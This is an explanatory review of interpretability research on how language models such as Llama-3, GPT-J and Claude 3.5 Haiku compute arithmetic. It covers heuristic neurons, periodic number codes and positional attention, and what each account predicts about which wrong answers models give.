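Here r is the right answer, r′ is the answer to the problem that supplied the patch, and P and P* are the probabilities before and after patching. Suppose a patch raises the probability of 38 from 0.001 to 0.002 and lowers the probability of 158, the right answer, from 0.9 to 0.6. The two terms are 1 and 0.5, so the component scores 0.75.

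Three of the attention heads that copy information to the equals sign are used for all four arithmetic operations. Addition needs three more, while multiplication needs 17 more. The copied activity already encodes the numbers in some detail, because neurons in the model's first MLP respond to properties of a single number. For example, one neuron responds to numbers near 17 or 170, and another responds to numbers ending in 8.

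The researchers scored individual neurons in the same way and kept 200 in each middle and late layer, or 3,200 for each operation. This search favours neurons that help produce the right answer. A neuron that mainly raises the probability of another number, such as 168, makes the right answer, 158, less likely, so it gets a low or negative score. The search could therefore easily have missed neurons that cause mistakes, especially since it used only problems the model solved correctly.

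### What the neurons respond to

Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activity for pairs of numbers up to 300, looked for patterns and wrote rules to describe them. The table gives an example of each of four kinds of rule.

| Kind of rule | When the neuron is active | Numbers it raises most |
|---|---|---|
| Range | the sum is between 240 and 270 | 254, 255, 253, 256 |
| Digit pattern | the sum has a tens digit of 6 | 164, 163, 464, 363 |
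| Remainder | the difference is a multiple of 8 | 192, 384, 288, 576 |
| Identical operands | a number minus itself | 0 |

Division has one more kind of neuron, which raises two to four unrelated answers. Other neurons respond to only one operand, for example when the first number is below 50. These often supply information to later layers instead of raising particular answers.

To decide whether a neuron follows a rule, the researchers compared a list of the problems that fit the rule with an equally long list of the problems on which the neuron was most active. For neurons that raise answers, they weighted the activity by how much the neuron raises the correct answer. They labelled the neuron with that rule if at least 60% of the two lists matched. They labelled 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation.

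### Adding up the votes for 226 − 68

The neuron for answers between 150 and 180 promotes all 31 whole numbers in that range. The table combines this neuron's rule with three made-up rules of the kinds described in the paper and gives each rule one vote.

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Tens digit is 5 | Leaves 2 when divided by 3 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
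| 155 | yes | no | yes | yes | 3 |
| 157 | yes | no | yes | no | 2 |
| 168 | yes | yes | no | no | 2 |
| 258 | no | yes | yes | no | 2 |

The right answer wins, although each rule alone allows many others. In the real model the votes are unequal. A neuron's support for a number is its activity, a, multiplied by the amount, w, by which its fixed pattern raises that number's logit. The total support for a number r is then:

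S(r) = a₁w₁(r) + a₂w₂(r) + a₃w₃(r) + …

Different failures would lead to different mistakes. If the neuron for a last digit of 8 doesn't respond, 158 ties with 152 and 155. If the neurons for the tens digit and the remainder don't respond, 158 ties with 168 and 178. So someone who knew which neurons would fail could, in principle, use the heuristics account to predict exactly which wrong answer a model gives.

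### Switching heuristics off

To test whether the heuristics matter, Nikankin and colleagues took 100 solved problems that fit a rule and 100 that didn't, then set the activity of every neuron with that label to zero. The problem 226 − 68, for instance, fits the rule that the first number is even. For most rules, accuracy fell more on the problems that fit. The average drop was 29 points, from a starting accuracy of 95%. (The 95% is puzzling, because the model had supposedly solved all these problems. It matches the model's accuracy on arithmetic in general.)

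The paper gives two reasons why accuracy didn't fall further. Some neurons don't respond to every problem that fits their rule, and other heuristics still support the right answer.

In another test, the researchers took one problem at a time and switched off neurons whose rules matched it. This reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules didn't match. In Pythia-6.9B, an older model, switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

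These tests predict which problems a damaged model will get wrong, and the predictions were right on average. But part of the result follows from the method, because a neuron gets its label for being most active on problems that fit the rule, and setting an inactive neuron to zero changes nothing. The tests show that the neurons help produce the answers, but they are weaker evidence that the labels describe what the neurons do.

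The paper reports only the damaged model's accuracy, though its wrong answers would have been more informative. The model should give answers with the right last digit but the wrong size when it loses its range neurons, and answers of about the right size but with the wrong last digit when it loses its last-digit neurons.

### Why some problems fail

Nikankin and colleagues also considered two explanations for the intact model's mistakes. A problem might fit the rules of too few neurons, or the neurons might give the right answer too little support. They compared 50 problems the model got right with 50 it got wrong.

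The problems the model failed fit the rules of more neurons, on average, than the problems it solved, which counts against the idea that it lacks heuristics for the failed ones. Total support for the right answer was slightly higher on the solved problems, so the researchers concluded that weak support is the main reason for failure.

The neuron count would have been the more useful predictor because it depends only on the numbers in the problem and on existing labels, so anyone could have used it to forecast failures before running the model. But the count differed between correctly and incorrectly answered problems in the opposite direction from the one expected. Measuring support requires running the model on the problem, and by then its answer is already available.

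These neurons write the answer, so we would expect them to support the right number less when the model gets it wrong. Finding weaker support is still somewhat informative, because the error could have come from another part of the model. But the difference was slight, and an average difference between two groups of 50 doesn't show that support can distinguish individual failures from successes.

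The gap in support between the right answer and the strongest wrong answer would be a better measure than the total support for the right answer, because the model writes whichever number has the highest logit. For example, support of 10 for the right answer is too little if another number gets 11, even though 9 would be enough if no other number got more than 5.

The mix of operations is another problem. Llama3-8B got 97% of additions right, 96% of subtractions, 84% of multiplications and 92% of whole-number divisions. There are far more possible divisions than multiplications with answers below 1,000, so by these figures more than half of its errors were in division. A plain random sample of failures would therefore consist mostly of divisions, unlike a sample of successes. Nikankin and colleagues don't give the mix in their two samples, so the differences between the samples could partly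 be differences between operations. The results may also have little to do with addition.

### From weak support to a particular wrong answer

Predicting an error includes predicting which wrong number the model will give, and the neurons' labels alone can hardly do this. Nikankin and colleagues define each rule about results by the true answer, so a range neuron should be active when the true answer is in its range. If every such neuron followed its rule perfectly and gave equal support to every number that fit it, the right answer would have the support of every active neuron, and another number could have as much support but never more.

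Mistakes must therefore come from neurons departing from their labels. A neuron can keep its label even if 40% of the problems that activate it most don't fit the rule, so many departures are possible, but the label doesn't describe them.

Uneven support could also cause mistakes, and here the weights can be used to make specific predictions. The range neuron in the table above covers sums from 240 to 270 but raises 254 the most, so on a problem whose answer is 262, it may raise 254 more than 262. The digit-pattern neuron raises 163 almost as much as 164, so it would do little to stop a model from writing 163 when the answer is 164. One neuron has only a small effect, but the same calculation can be done for thousands of them together.

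A proper test, which Nikankin and colleagues didn't run, would add up the support for every number below 1,000, set the right answer aside, and check whether the strongest remaining number is the one the model wrote. The experimenters would have to take each neuron's activity from its label. If they used the activity measured on the failed problem, they would mostly be recalculating the model's output, and a match would be weak evidence about heuristics. Random guessing would succeed about once in 1,000 tries, but always guessing a number close to the right answer would be a fairer baseline.

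Baeumel and colleagues found neurons similar to the heuristic neurons in their digit circuits, some active for particular digits and others for particular ranges of results. They suggest that the heuristic neurons may be parts of digit-by-digit circuits. If they are right, failures should often leave two digits of a three-digit answer correct. Their study of individual neurons was small and preliminary, but Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) provide some support in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*. Among the labels they gave to addition neurons in Llama-3-8B, digit patterns in the result were the most common (808), ahead of remainders (596) and ranges (387).

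### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a similar combination of partial answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They trained a second, more readable network to imitate the model's MLPs. The units of this second network, called features, often have a recognizable meaning. For each prompt, the researchers drew an attribution graph, which shows how the active features influence one another and the answer.

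The difference between features and neurons may not matter much. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits made of neurons could be as small and as accurate as circuits made of learned features, at least for choosing between singular and plural verbs.

In the graph for 36 + 59, the model works out the rough size and the last digit in parallel:

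- For the size, a feature for adding something near 57 feeds a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60. That feeds a feature for sums near 92.
- For the last digit, a feature for numbers ending in 9 leads to a feature for adding a 6 and a 9, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5.

The two results together favour 95. The other nearby numbers ending in 5 are 85 and 105, which are 7 and 13 away from 92. The rough estimate can be wrong by almost 5 in either direction without changing the answer. An estimate below 90 would be closer to 85, and the model would make an off-by-ten error.

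In this graph, the carry from 6 + 9 = 15 is part of the estimate of the sum's size, not a separate step. This is closer to the noisy running estimate in *The Shape of Addition*, where a wrong carry also comes from an inaccurate size, than to the lookahead rule. But the graph for one sum doesn't show how much the rough estimate varies, so it can't be used to predict how often the model will fail or on which sums.

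The model's own explanation would be no help. When the researchers asked how it got 95, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

Lindsey and colleagues predicted some of the wrong answers a model would give when they changed its features. The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in some academic citations. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to produce the year, 1995, which amounts to adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the model's answer changed to 1998. The last digit became 8, as expected, and the rest of the year stayed the same. The researchers also say that they labelled their features before measuring the effects of such changes, which makes this result closer to a forecast than to an explanation fitted afterward.

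Similar interventions on the model as it computed 36 + 59 had mixed results. When Anthropic researchers suppressed the features for a last digit of 6, the model answered 98, whose last digit fits adding 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a last digit of 9 should have given 92, from adding 6 and 6, but the model answered 91.

The researchers caused all these mistakes themselves. The addition examples in Lindsey and colleagues' study are all problems the intact model gets right, so they didn't trace any natural addition error. They chose their examples from successful cases, and estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. To trace a natural error, researchers could find a sum where the model wrote 85 instead of 95, then check whether the feature for the sum's size was too low.

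### Later attempts to explain errors

No study from 2026 seems to have used heuristics to predict which wrong sum a model will write. Naganna and colleagues, whose study is closest to the original work, looked for heuristic neurons in three Llama-3 models, using arithmetic written in symbols, as Python code and as short word problems. Many of the important neurons were the same in all three formats.

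They then took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the activity of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions, and 80% to 85% of failed multiplications. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

The high repair rates don't explain the failures. The successful run was on the same two numbers, and the copied neurons are the ones that write the answer, so the patch largely supplies the right answer. It would probably work whatever had gone wrong earlier in the failed run. The researchers also measured only whether the patch restored the right answer, not which wrong answer it replaced.

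In their tests, Llama-3-8B got 75.4% of multiplications right when they were written in symbols, 96.9% in code and 65.3% in word problems. The rules concern only the numbers and the answer, so a problem fits the same rules in every format. We therefore can't use the rules a problem fits to predict in which format the model will fail.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) links a group of neurons to addition errors on larger numbers. Its researchers identified 28 addition neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B and switched off every other neuron in that layer's MLP. Accuracy on addition fell only from 95% to 86%, and most of the errors were on larger numbers. The researchers suggest that they had left out neurons whose activity repeats over longer intervals, which would help with larger numbers. This explanation is sensible, but they proposed it after seeing the errors and didn't predict which sums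 would be wrong.

Attribution graphs can also help detect errors. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) found that the graphs for correct and incorrect steps in written arithmetic differ in overall structure. These differences could predict whether a step is wrong, but not what the model wrote. In one case, strengthening a feature for multiplication corrected a subtraction error. That error may have come more from the choice of operation than from the calculation.

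The work that comes closest to predicting a specific wrong token concerns plus and minus signs. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied five open models on two tasks where signs are easy to get wrong. The tasks were calculating determinants, which combine products of numbers with alternating signs, and integration by parts, a calculus rule that introduces a minus sign each time it is used. In one determinant, Qwen-2.5-72B wrote a single minus instead of a plus, did everything else correctly, and answered 323 instead of 83.

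In that model, layers 75 and 78 push towards a minus whether or not it is correct. Layer 77 counteracts this push, most strongly when the model writes a plus. So Qwen's errors should mostly be minuses where a plus belongs, and should occur when layer 77 counteracts the push too weakly. In the integration task, the model never wrote a plus at the points the researchers examined, so every sign error there was a wrong minus. Across all five models, wrong minuses outnumbered wrong pluses by 1,037 to 491.

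This account predicts errors better than a general finding of weak support, because it specifies the direction of the mistake. But a sign has only two possible values, so it is much easier to predict than a three-digit sum. The account also differs between models. In Llama-3.3-70B, layer 79 strengthens whichever sign the model is already writing, so it gives no reason to expect more wrong minuses than wrong pluses.

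Agarwal and colleagues fixed their main predictions before looking at new data, and 23 of 29 checks succeeded. In one test on Llama-3.3-70B, removing the part of the residual stream that favours a minus reversed 13 of 14 wrong minuses in the integration task. It also turned correct minuses into pluses, so the test shows where the model represents the sign but not why it produced the wrong one. In Phi-4, where about 15 layers contribute to the sign, the same method reversed almost none of the errors.

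## Periodic number codes, off-by-ten errors and parity

Many of the heuristic neurons in Llama3-8B respond to a last digit or a remainder. A neuron can only do this if its input is similar for 7, 17 and 27. Several studies have found that language models represent numbers roughly as a combination of waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. If models add with such a code, their answers should be off by ten far more often than by one.

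### A number as a set of dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models, mainly GPT-J, an open model from 2021 that has a single token for every number up to 361. They propose that the model's activity for a number a is a weighted combination of nine quantities:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first quantity grows with the number. Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle, and that position makes a full turn every T numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole code a helix because a line combined with a circle makes a spiral.

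For 47, the nine quantities are 47, then −1 and 0 for period 2, −0.81 and 0.59 for period 5, −0.31 and −0.95 for period 10, and −0.98 and 0.19 for period 100. The hand on the period-10 dial is at 252°, seven tenths of a turn, as it is for every number ending in 7.

A model with this code can add two numbers by adding their angles. The table does this for 47 + 25.

| Period | Angle for 47 | Angle for 25 | Sum, minus full turns | Answers that fit |
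|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | even numbers |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | 2, 7, 12, 17, … |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | 2, 12, 22, 32, … |
| 100 | 169.2° | 90° | 259.2° | 72 |

This method has no separate carrying step. On the period-10 dial, 7 + 5 passes a full turn and ends at 2. The period-100 dial adds the full numbers, not just their last digits, so its result already includes the carry.

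To test whether GPT-J uses the code, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum and patched in the activity for the original number. At the best layer, the real activity raised the logit of the original answer by 8.34, and a reconstruction from the nine quantities raised it by 7.21. A reconstruction from powers of the number (a, a², a³ and so on) raised it by only 3.09.

The evidence that the model adds by rotating periodic number codes is less direct. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the codes of the two numbers to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a code for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines the two codes, but they suspect it uses the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The code for the sum also fitted Llama3.1-8B less well, so that model may use other methods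 too.

### Why the closest rival is ten away

Suppose each wave of period T gives a candidate answer r support equal to cos(2π(r − s)/T), where s is the true sum. The table applies this formula to 47 + 25 = 72, with the simplifying assumption that every wave has the same weight.

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
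| 62 or 82 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 52 or 92 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 3.31 |
| 70 or 74 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 71 or 73 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 67 or 77 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

The closest alternatives to 72 are 62 and 82, and only the period-100 wave separates them from it. They would remain the closest unless that wave had about 14 times the weight of each of the other waves.

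Noise also blurs the period-100 wave most easily, because neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, compared with 36° on the period-10 wave. If the period-100 wave peaks at 66 instead of 72, then 62 gets more support than 72. In general, the answer goes wrong when the peak is off by more than 5, the same margin as in the graph for 36 + 59.

If the peak's error were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4, the peak would be off by more than 5 in about 21% of sums and by more than 15 in about 0.02%. Nearly all the mistakes would then be off by exactly ten, and very few by twenty.

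Other failures lead to other mistakes:

- If the waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 fail, the answer is close to the right one but often has the wrong last digit.
- If only the period-2 wave and a rough size survive, the answer is wrong but has the right parity (it is even when it should be even), such as 70 or 74.
- If only the period-5 wave and a rough size survive, the last digit may be wrong by five, as in 67 or 77.

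The code therefore predicts which wrong answer a model gives, which is the strongest kind of prediction. But this simple version can't predict which sums go wrong, because the gap between the right answer and competing answers is the same for every sum. The lookahead rule is better at predicting which sums go wrong than which wrong answer the model gives.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found some independent evidence that representing only a number's size is too imprecise for addition. They fitted a straight line to GPT-J's activity for the numbers 0 to 99, with an R² of 0.997. But adding positions along that line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums under 100, while GPT-J got more than 80% right.

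### Deleting the slow waves and the fast ones

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, tested these predictions on GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it to add two numbers up to 260, and it got 99.74% of sums right. They then deleted either the slow waves, with periods longer than about 10, or the fast ones.

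Deleting slow waves from the MLPs reduced accuracy to 35.89% and produced errors such as 10, 50 and 100. Deleting fast waves from the attention layers reduced accuracy to 78.36%, and every error was smaller than 6. Deleting slow waves from attention or fast waves from the MLPs made little difference. With only the period-2 wave, the answer still had the right parity 99.59% of the time.

These results closely match the derivation, but the method partly guarantees them. The filter removes whatever a component contributes to the logits at the chosen periods. Without the long-period waves, little in the logits can distinguish 108 from 98 or 118, so almost all remaining errors are off by a multiple of ten.

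A comparison with an undamaged model is better evidence. Zhou and colleagues also trained GPT-2-XL from scratch on the same sums. This version developed no fast waves and got 94.44% right, and all its wrong answers were within 2 of the correct one. These are the small errors that the account predicts for a model without fast waves.

The fast waves seem to come from the number tokens' embeddings, the lists of values that represent tokens at the model's input. GPT-2-small reached only 53.95% accuracy when trained from scratch on the sums, but 100% in all five runs when its embeddings were copied from the pretrained model and frozen.

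### How often models are wrong by ten

Zhou and colleagues also looked at the errors of models they hadn't fine-tuned. They gave GPT-J and Phi-2 four solved examples and the other models none.

| Model | Errors that were a multiple of ten |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 100% |
| GPT-J | 93% |
| PaLM-2 | 87% |
| Phi-2 | 73% |

If the last digit of a wrong answer were random, about 10% of errors would be multiples of ten, so the pattern is very strong. However, the percentages are given without error counts, and GPT-4 probably made few mistakes on sums this small. The figures also include errors of 20 or 100 as well as errors of ten, so they show that the last digit is usually right, but not that the tens digit is usually off by one.

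Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J got 19.5% of sums of two numbers below 100 wrong. More than half of its wrong answers were numbers, and most of those were off by exactly ten, with 45.7% ten too low and 27.9% ten too high.

A missed carry would also make an answer ten too low, as when a model adds 47 and 25 and writes 62. If missed carries caused these errors, the units digits in the affected sums should add to ten or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that sums with a carry were not significantly more common among these errors than among other errors. Their figures imply at least 445 answers that were ten too low, so a large effect would have been hard to miss. The result also counts against a noisy carry estimate in GPT-J, since a model can only drop a carry that exists.

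They attribute the errors to the last stage, where the model converts the code into logits. Across the possible answers, GPT-J's logits rise and fall mainly with a period of ten, so answers ten away from the right one also score highly. The logits also tend to slope downward, which favours smaller answers and would explain why errors of −10 are more common than errors of +10.

This explanation is plausible, but it partly restates the finding, since answers that GPT-J often writes by mistake must have high logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark also looked at the logits after seeing the errors. They didn't predict which sums would fail, beyond noting that the downward slope should make larger answers harder.

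Models that write one digit at a time fit the off-by-ten pattern less well. Baeumel and colleagues report 391 instead of 401 as a typical mistake, which is off by ten. They also report 400 instead of 398, which is off by two. A model that got the last digit right but only approximated the number's size would have written 388 or 408.

### Close in digits, far in value

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2025) starts from a similar pattern of errors but proposes a different code. It reports that for 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, models are more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. Each of the likelier answers has only one wrong digit, even though it is further from the correct value.

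Levy and Geva tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers, each with a total below 1,000. Most wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the last. In the longer 2024 version of the paper, they report that most of GPT-4o's wrong answers on sums of 15 numbers were also off by a multiple of ten.

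Such errors could still come from carrying. When seven numbers are added, the carry from the units column can be anything from 0 to 6, and a wrong carry makes the answer wrong by a multiple of ten. Levy and Geva suggest that the model behaves as if it had misread a digit, but they don't separate misread digits from wrong carries.

Their second task avoids this problem because it involves no addition. Llama 3 8B had to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit, such as 121 and 171. It was wrong 6% of the time when the units differed, 3% when the tens differed and 8% when the hundreds differed. If the model compared the numbers by overall size, differences in the hundreds should have been the easiest.

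Levy and Geva propose that models represent each digit of a number on its own circle. They trained probes to find a digit's angle on its circle and tested them on 200 unseen numbers. On average, the probes recovered every digit of the number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. The probes did much worse with numbers written in other bases. Base 5 came closest, with 67% in Llama and 72% in Mistral, and no other base exceeded 16%.

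To check whether the model uses these circles, the experimenters gave it problems such as 375 + 0 and flipped one digit to the opposite side of its circle. Flipping the tens digit, for example, should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number 10% of the time for tens and 15% for units and hundreds, and about half the results were close to it. A similar intervention based on a straight-line code succeeded less than 1% of the time. The circles therefore affect the answer, but flipping digits on them doesn't control it precisely.

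The two codes are hard to tell apart because they place each number at similar angles. On the circle for the tens digit, 47 is at 4 × 36° = 144°. On Kantamneni and Tegmark's period-100 circle, it is at 169.2°. The difference comes entirely from the units digit and is never more than 32.4°. A probe that finds one of these circles could therefore be detecting much of the other.

The codes differ more in how they handle carries. For 47 + 25, the tens circle gives 4 + 2 = 6, so the model still needs to add a carry from the units. The period-100 dial gives 72 directly. Answers that are ten too low should therefore be concentrated in sums where the units carry if the model adds digit by digit, but not if it uses the period-100 dial.

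GPT-J's errors fit a periodic, dial-like number code better than a code that stores each digit separately. In Llama-3-8B, however, Baeumel and colleagues could usually change the tens digit without changing the hundreds digit, which fits separate digits better. Nobody seems to have repeated Kantamneni and Tegmark's carry test on Llama's errors, although it requires only the model's answers.

### Wrong digits with the right parity

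Multiplication provides the clearest sign that a period-2 wave might survive when others fail. *Close enough?* (October 2026) tested five small models on 16,991 problems, from one-digit by one-digit to three-digit by four-digit multiplication. The formula for a noisy carry estimate had already done worse than a flat line on two-digit products, where the carry potential can reach 17.

Qwen3.5-2B wrote 3,542 wrong tens digits, and 92.7% of them had the same parity as the right digit. If the right digit was 4, for example, the model was far more likely to write 2 or 8 than 3 or 5. Four of the nine possible wrong digits have the right parity, so random guessing would give 44.4%.

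| Model | Products right | Wrong tens digits with the right parity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4% | 67.9% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 28.8% | 44.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% | 45.2% |

All three Qwen models show the effect to some degree, while Gemma and Llama are at chance. Tokenization doesn't seem to explain the difference. Gemma, like Qwen, uses one token per digit, and Llama didn't show the effect even when spaces were put between digits to make it do the same.

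The researchers suggest that Gemma and Llama may be too inaccurate to show the parity effect, because they are close to guessing on the larger products. But low accuracy doesn't necessarily remove the effect. Qwen3.5-2B's accuracy was only 26.5% on products of two three-digit numbers, yet 91% of its wrong hundreds digits had the right parity.

The units digit gives much weaker evidence. In the units column, 89.8% of wrong digits had the right parity, but the chance level was also high, at 79.1%, because three quarters of all products are even and the model tends to write even digits. In the two highest columns, most wrong digits were off by one (64% in the ten-thousands and 85% in the hundred-thousands), which looks more like a carry problem. Only the largest products reach these columns, so these percentages are based on fewer errors.

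*Close enough?* connects the parity effect to the periodic codes and proposes that Qwen tracks whether a digit is even or odd more reliably than which digit it is. This is a conjecture, since the researchers examined only the models' answers and left probes and patching to future work.

The connection also requires assuming that a period-2 wave represents the tens digit on its own. A period-2 wave for the whole number gives the parity of its last digit, so it can't explain why the tens digit has the right parity. A wave for the tens digit alone is possible in Qwen, which writes each digit as a separate token, but Kantamneni and Tegmark's evidence comes from models that write the whole answer as one token.

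Addition errors in a related model show the opposite pattern. When Qwen3-4B added ten-digit numbers, 93% of its errors at the fifth digit were off by one, which changes the parity. A wrong carry could produce these errors even in a model with a reliable code for parity. But tens digits in multiplication also depend on carries, so a full explanation would have to show why carries there so rarely make the parity wrong.

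### Does a cleaner code mean fewer mistakes?

If blurred waves cause errors, measuring the blur should help predict where a model will fail. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) come closest to doing this in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*. They trained probes based on waves to identify a number from its embedding alone. In most models, the probes were almost always right. In Llama 3 1B, they failed only on 0, 4, 977 and 999.

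The list is a forecast because anyone could compile it before the model did any sums. The researchers tested addition on numbers from 1 to 499, where 4 is the only one of the four listed numbers that can appear. They found that 4.61% of errors involved a listed number. They give no baseline, but the number 4 appears in only about 0.4% of these sums, so such sums were over eleven times as common among the errors as among all the problems. The forecast failed for subtraction, where 0.39% of errors and about 0.6% of problems involved a listed number.

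They then adjusted the four embeddings to fit the wave pattern. The error rate on problems involving these numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0% for addition and from 8.5% to 7.7% for multiplication. The adjustment didn't depend on the answer to any particular problem, so the drop is fairly good evidence that the irregular embeddings caused some of the errors. But most of the errors remained, and Kadlčík and colleagues call the experiment anecdotal in scale.

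OLMo 2 32B is a clear exception. Its embeddings hardly follow the wave pattern, yet it got only 0.05% of additions wrong, compared with 0.24% for Llama 3 8B. Accurate addition therefore does not require a clean wave code in the embeddings.

In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) extended the probes to later layers and to the model's answers. The probes recovered the right answer more often when the model went on to give it, and the researchers argue that the precision of the wave-like number representations determines accuracy.

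Their figures for Llama 3.2 3B give mixed support. In multiplication, which the model got right 90.4% of the time, a probe at some layer found the right answer for 73.9% of the correct outputs and 26.3% of the wrong ones. By these figures, the chance of an error is about 4% when a probe finds the right answer and 23% when none does. In division, the probes found the right answer for 94.1% of the correct outputs and 94.4% of the wrong ones, so they didn't help predict errors. For both operations, this kind of prediction requires already knowing the right answer.

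Štefánik and colleagues also pushed the model's activity towards the wave pattern for the right answer, which corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. But like the repairs by Naganna and colleagues, this gives the model the answer, so it doesn't explain the mistakes. They also tried removing single layers where the right answer often disappeared. One of the three removals for multiplication cut errors by 26%, and all three for division reduced errors. These results suggest that some layers spoil a correct result, but not that they do so by blurring the waves.

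A model can also have a good code for the operands but not for their sum. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that in a version of Llama-3.2-1B fine-tuned on arithmetic, probes could read the last digit of each operand but found almost no trace of the last digit of the sum. Accuracy collapsed on numbers with more digits even when the model's internal code improved.

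## Why accuracy breaks down on longer numbers

A model can represent every digit accurately and still fail on a long sum, because it also has to find the right digits to add. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024) divides each step of addition into finding the two digits and adding them to the carry. Adding is easier because there are only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 combinations of two digits and a carry, and two-digit sums contain all of them. Finding the digits depends on their positions in the text, which change with the length of the numbers.

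### How attention finds a column

Suppose a model with one token per digit is about to write the tens digit of 147 + 255. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. To collect the right digits, the model's heads must put most of their weight on the 4 and the first 5 of 255. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) includes an attention map for a small model that adds four-digit numbers. The paper reports that the model attends to the relevant digits of both numbers and, less strongly, to the digits before them.

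A model can't tell which column a digit belongs to from the digit alone. *Position Coupling* (2024) proves that a one-layer model with no information about position must start its answer the same way for any two prompts that contain the same tokens in a different order. Such a model would therefore begin its answers to 147 + 255 and 741 + 255 with the same digit, although the correct sums are 402 and 996.

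A model can match digits from the same column in three ways. Absolute position encoding, as *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) defines it, adds a separate code for each place in the text, so an attention head can learn, for example, that the tens digits are at places 2 and 6. Relative encoding makes attention depend on the distance between two tokens, so a head can learn to attend a certain distance back. Or each digit can carry a marker for its column, and a head can attend to the digit with the same marker in the other number.

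### One seven-digit sum, three wrong answers

A hypothetical model is trained only on sums of two five-digit numbers, with answers padded to six digits by a leading 0 if necessary. The first number fills places 1 to 5, the second fills 7 to 11, and the answer fills 13 to 18. In a longer sum such as 3152406 + 2431572 = 5583978, the first number fills places 1 to 7, the second fills 9 to 15, and the answer starts at 17. The predictions below assume that the model strictly follows a single rule, and they don't come from any of the papers.

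If the model finds digits by position, it treats place 17 as the tens digit of the answer, as it was in training. It adds the digits at places 4 and 10, where the tens digits used to be. These are now 2 and 4, so it writes 6. At place 18, it adds the 4 and 3 at places 5 and 11 and writes 7. It then stops with the answer 67, because every answer in training ended at place 18.

If the model finds digits by distance, it counts back 13 and 7 places from the digit it is writing. At places 17 and 18 this leads to the same digits, so the answer again starts with 67, but nothing in this rule makes the model stop there. At place 19 it adds 0 and 1, plus a carry from 6 + 5 in the next column, and writes 2. It is now adding 2406 from the end of one number to 4315 from the middle of the other. The next digit depends on a carry from a column that includes the plus sign, so the rule makes no prediction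 beyond 672.

Suppose each digit is marked with a letter for its column, with a for units, b for tens, and so on. The model has learned to add columns a to e and to write only a carry in column f. Given a six-digit sum whose correct answer is 583978, it gets the last five digits right but ignores the 1 and the 4 in column f, so it answers 083978. If each training example had started from a random letter, the later letters would be familiar too, and the model could get the whole sum right.

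Real models usually train on several lengths, so their rules can't be this rigid. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) predicts that absolute position encodings fail at the first unseen position, while relative ones get worse gradually. In a longer text, a head spreads its attention over more tokens, so the right token gets a smaller share. In one test at length 48, the highest attention weight was 0.69 in a model with one head and 0.30 in a model with four.

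### Changing how models find digits

In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2-small on 120,000 addition problems using numbers with 2 to 10 digits. The model wrote out each column's sum, including the carry, before giving its answer. It got 100% of the ten-digit problems right but none of the eleven-digit ones.

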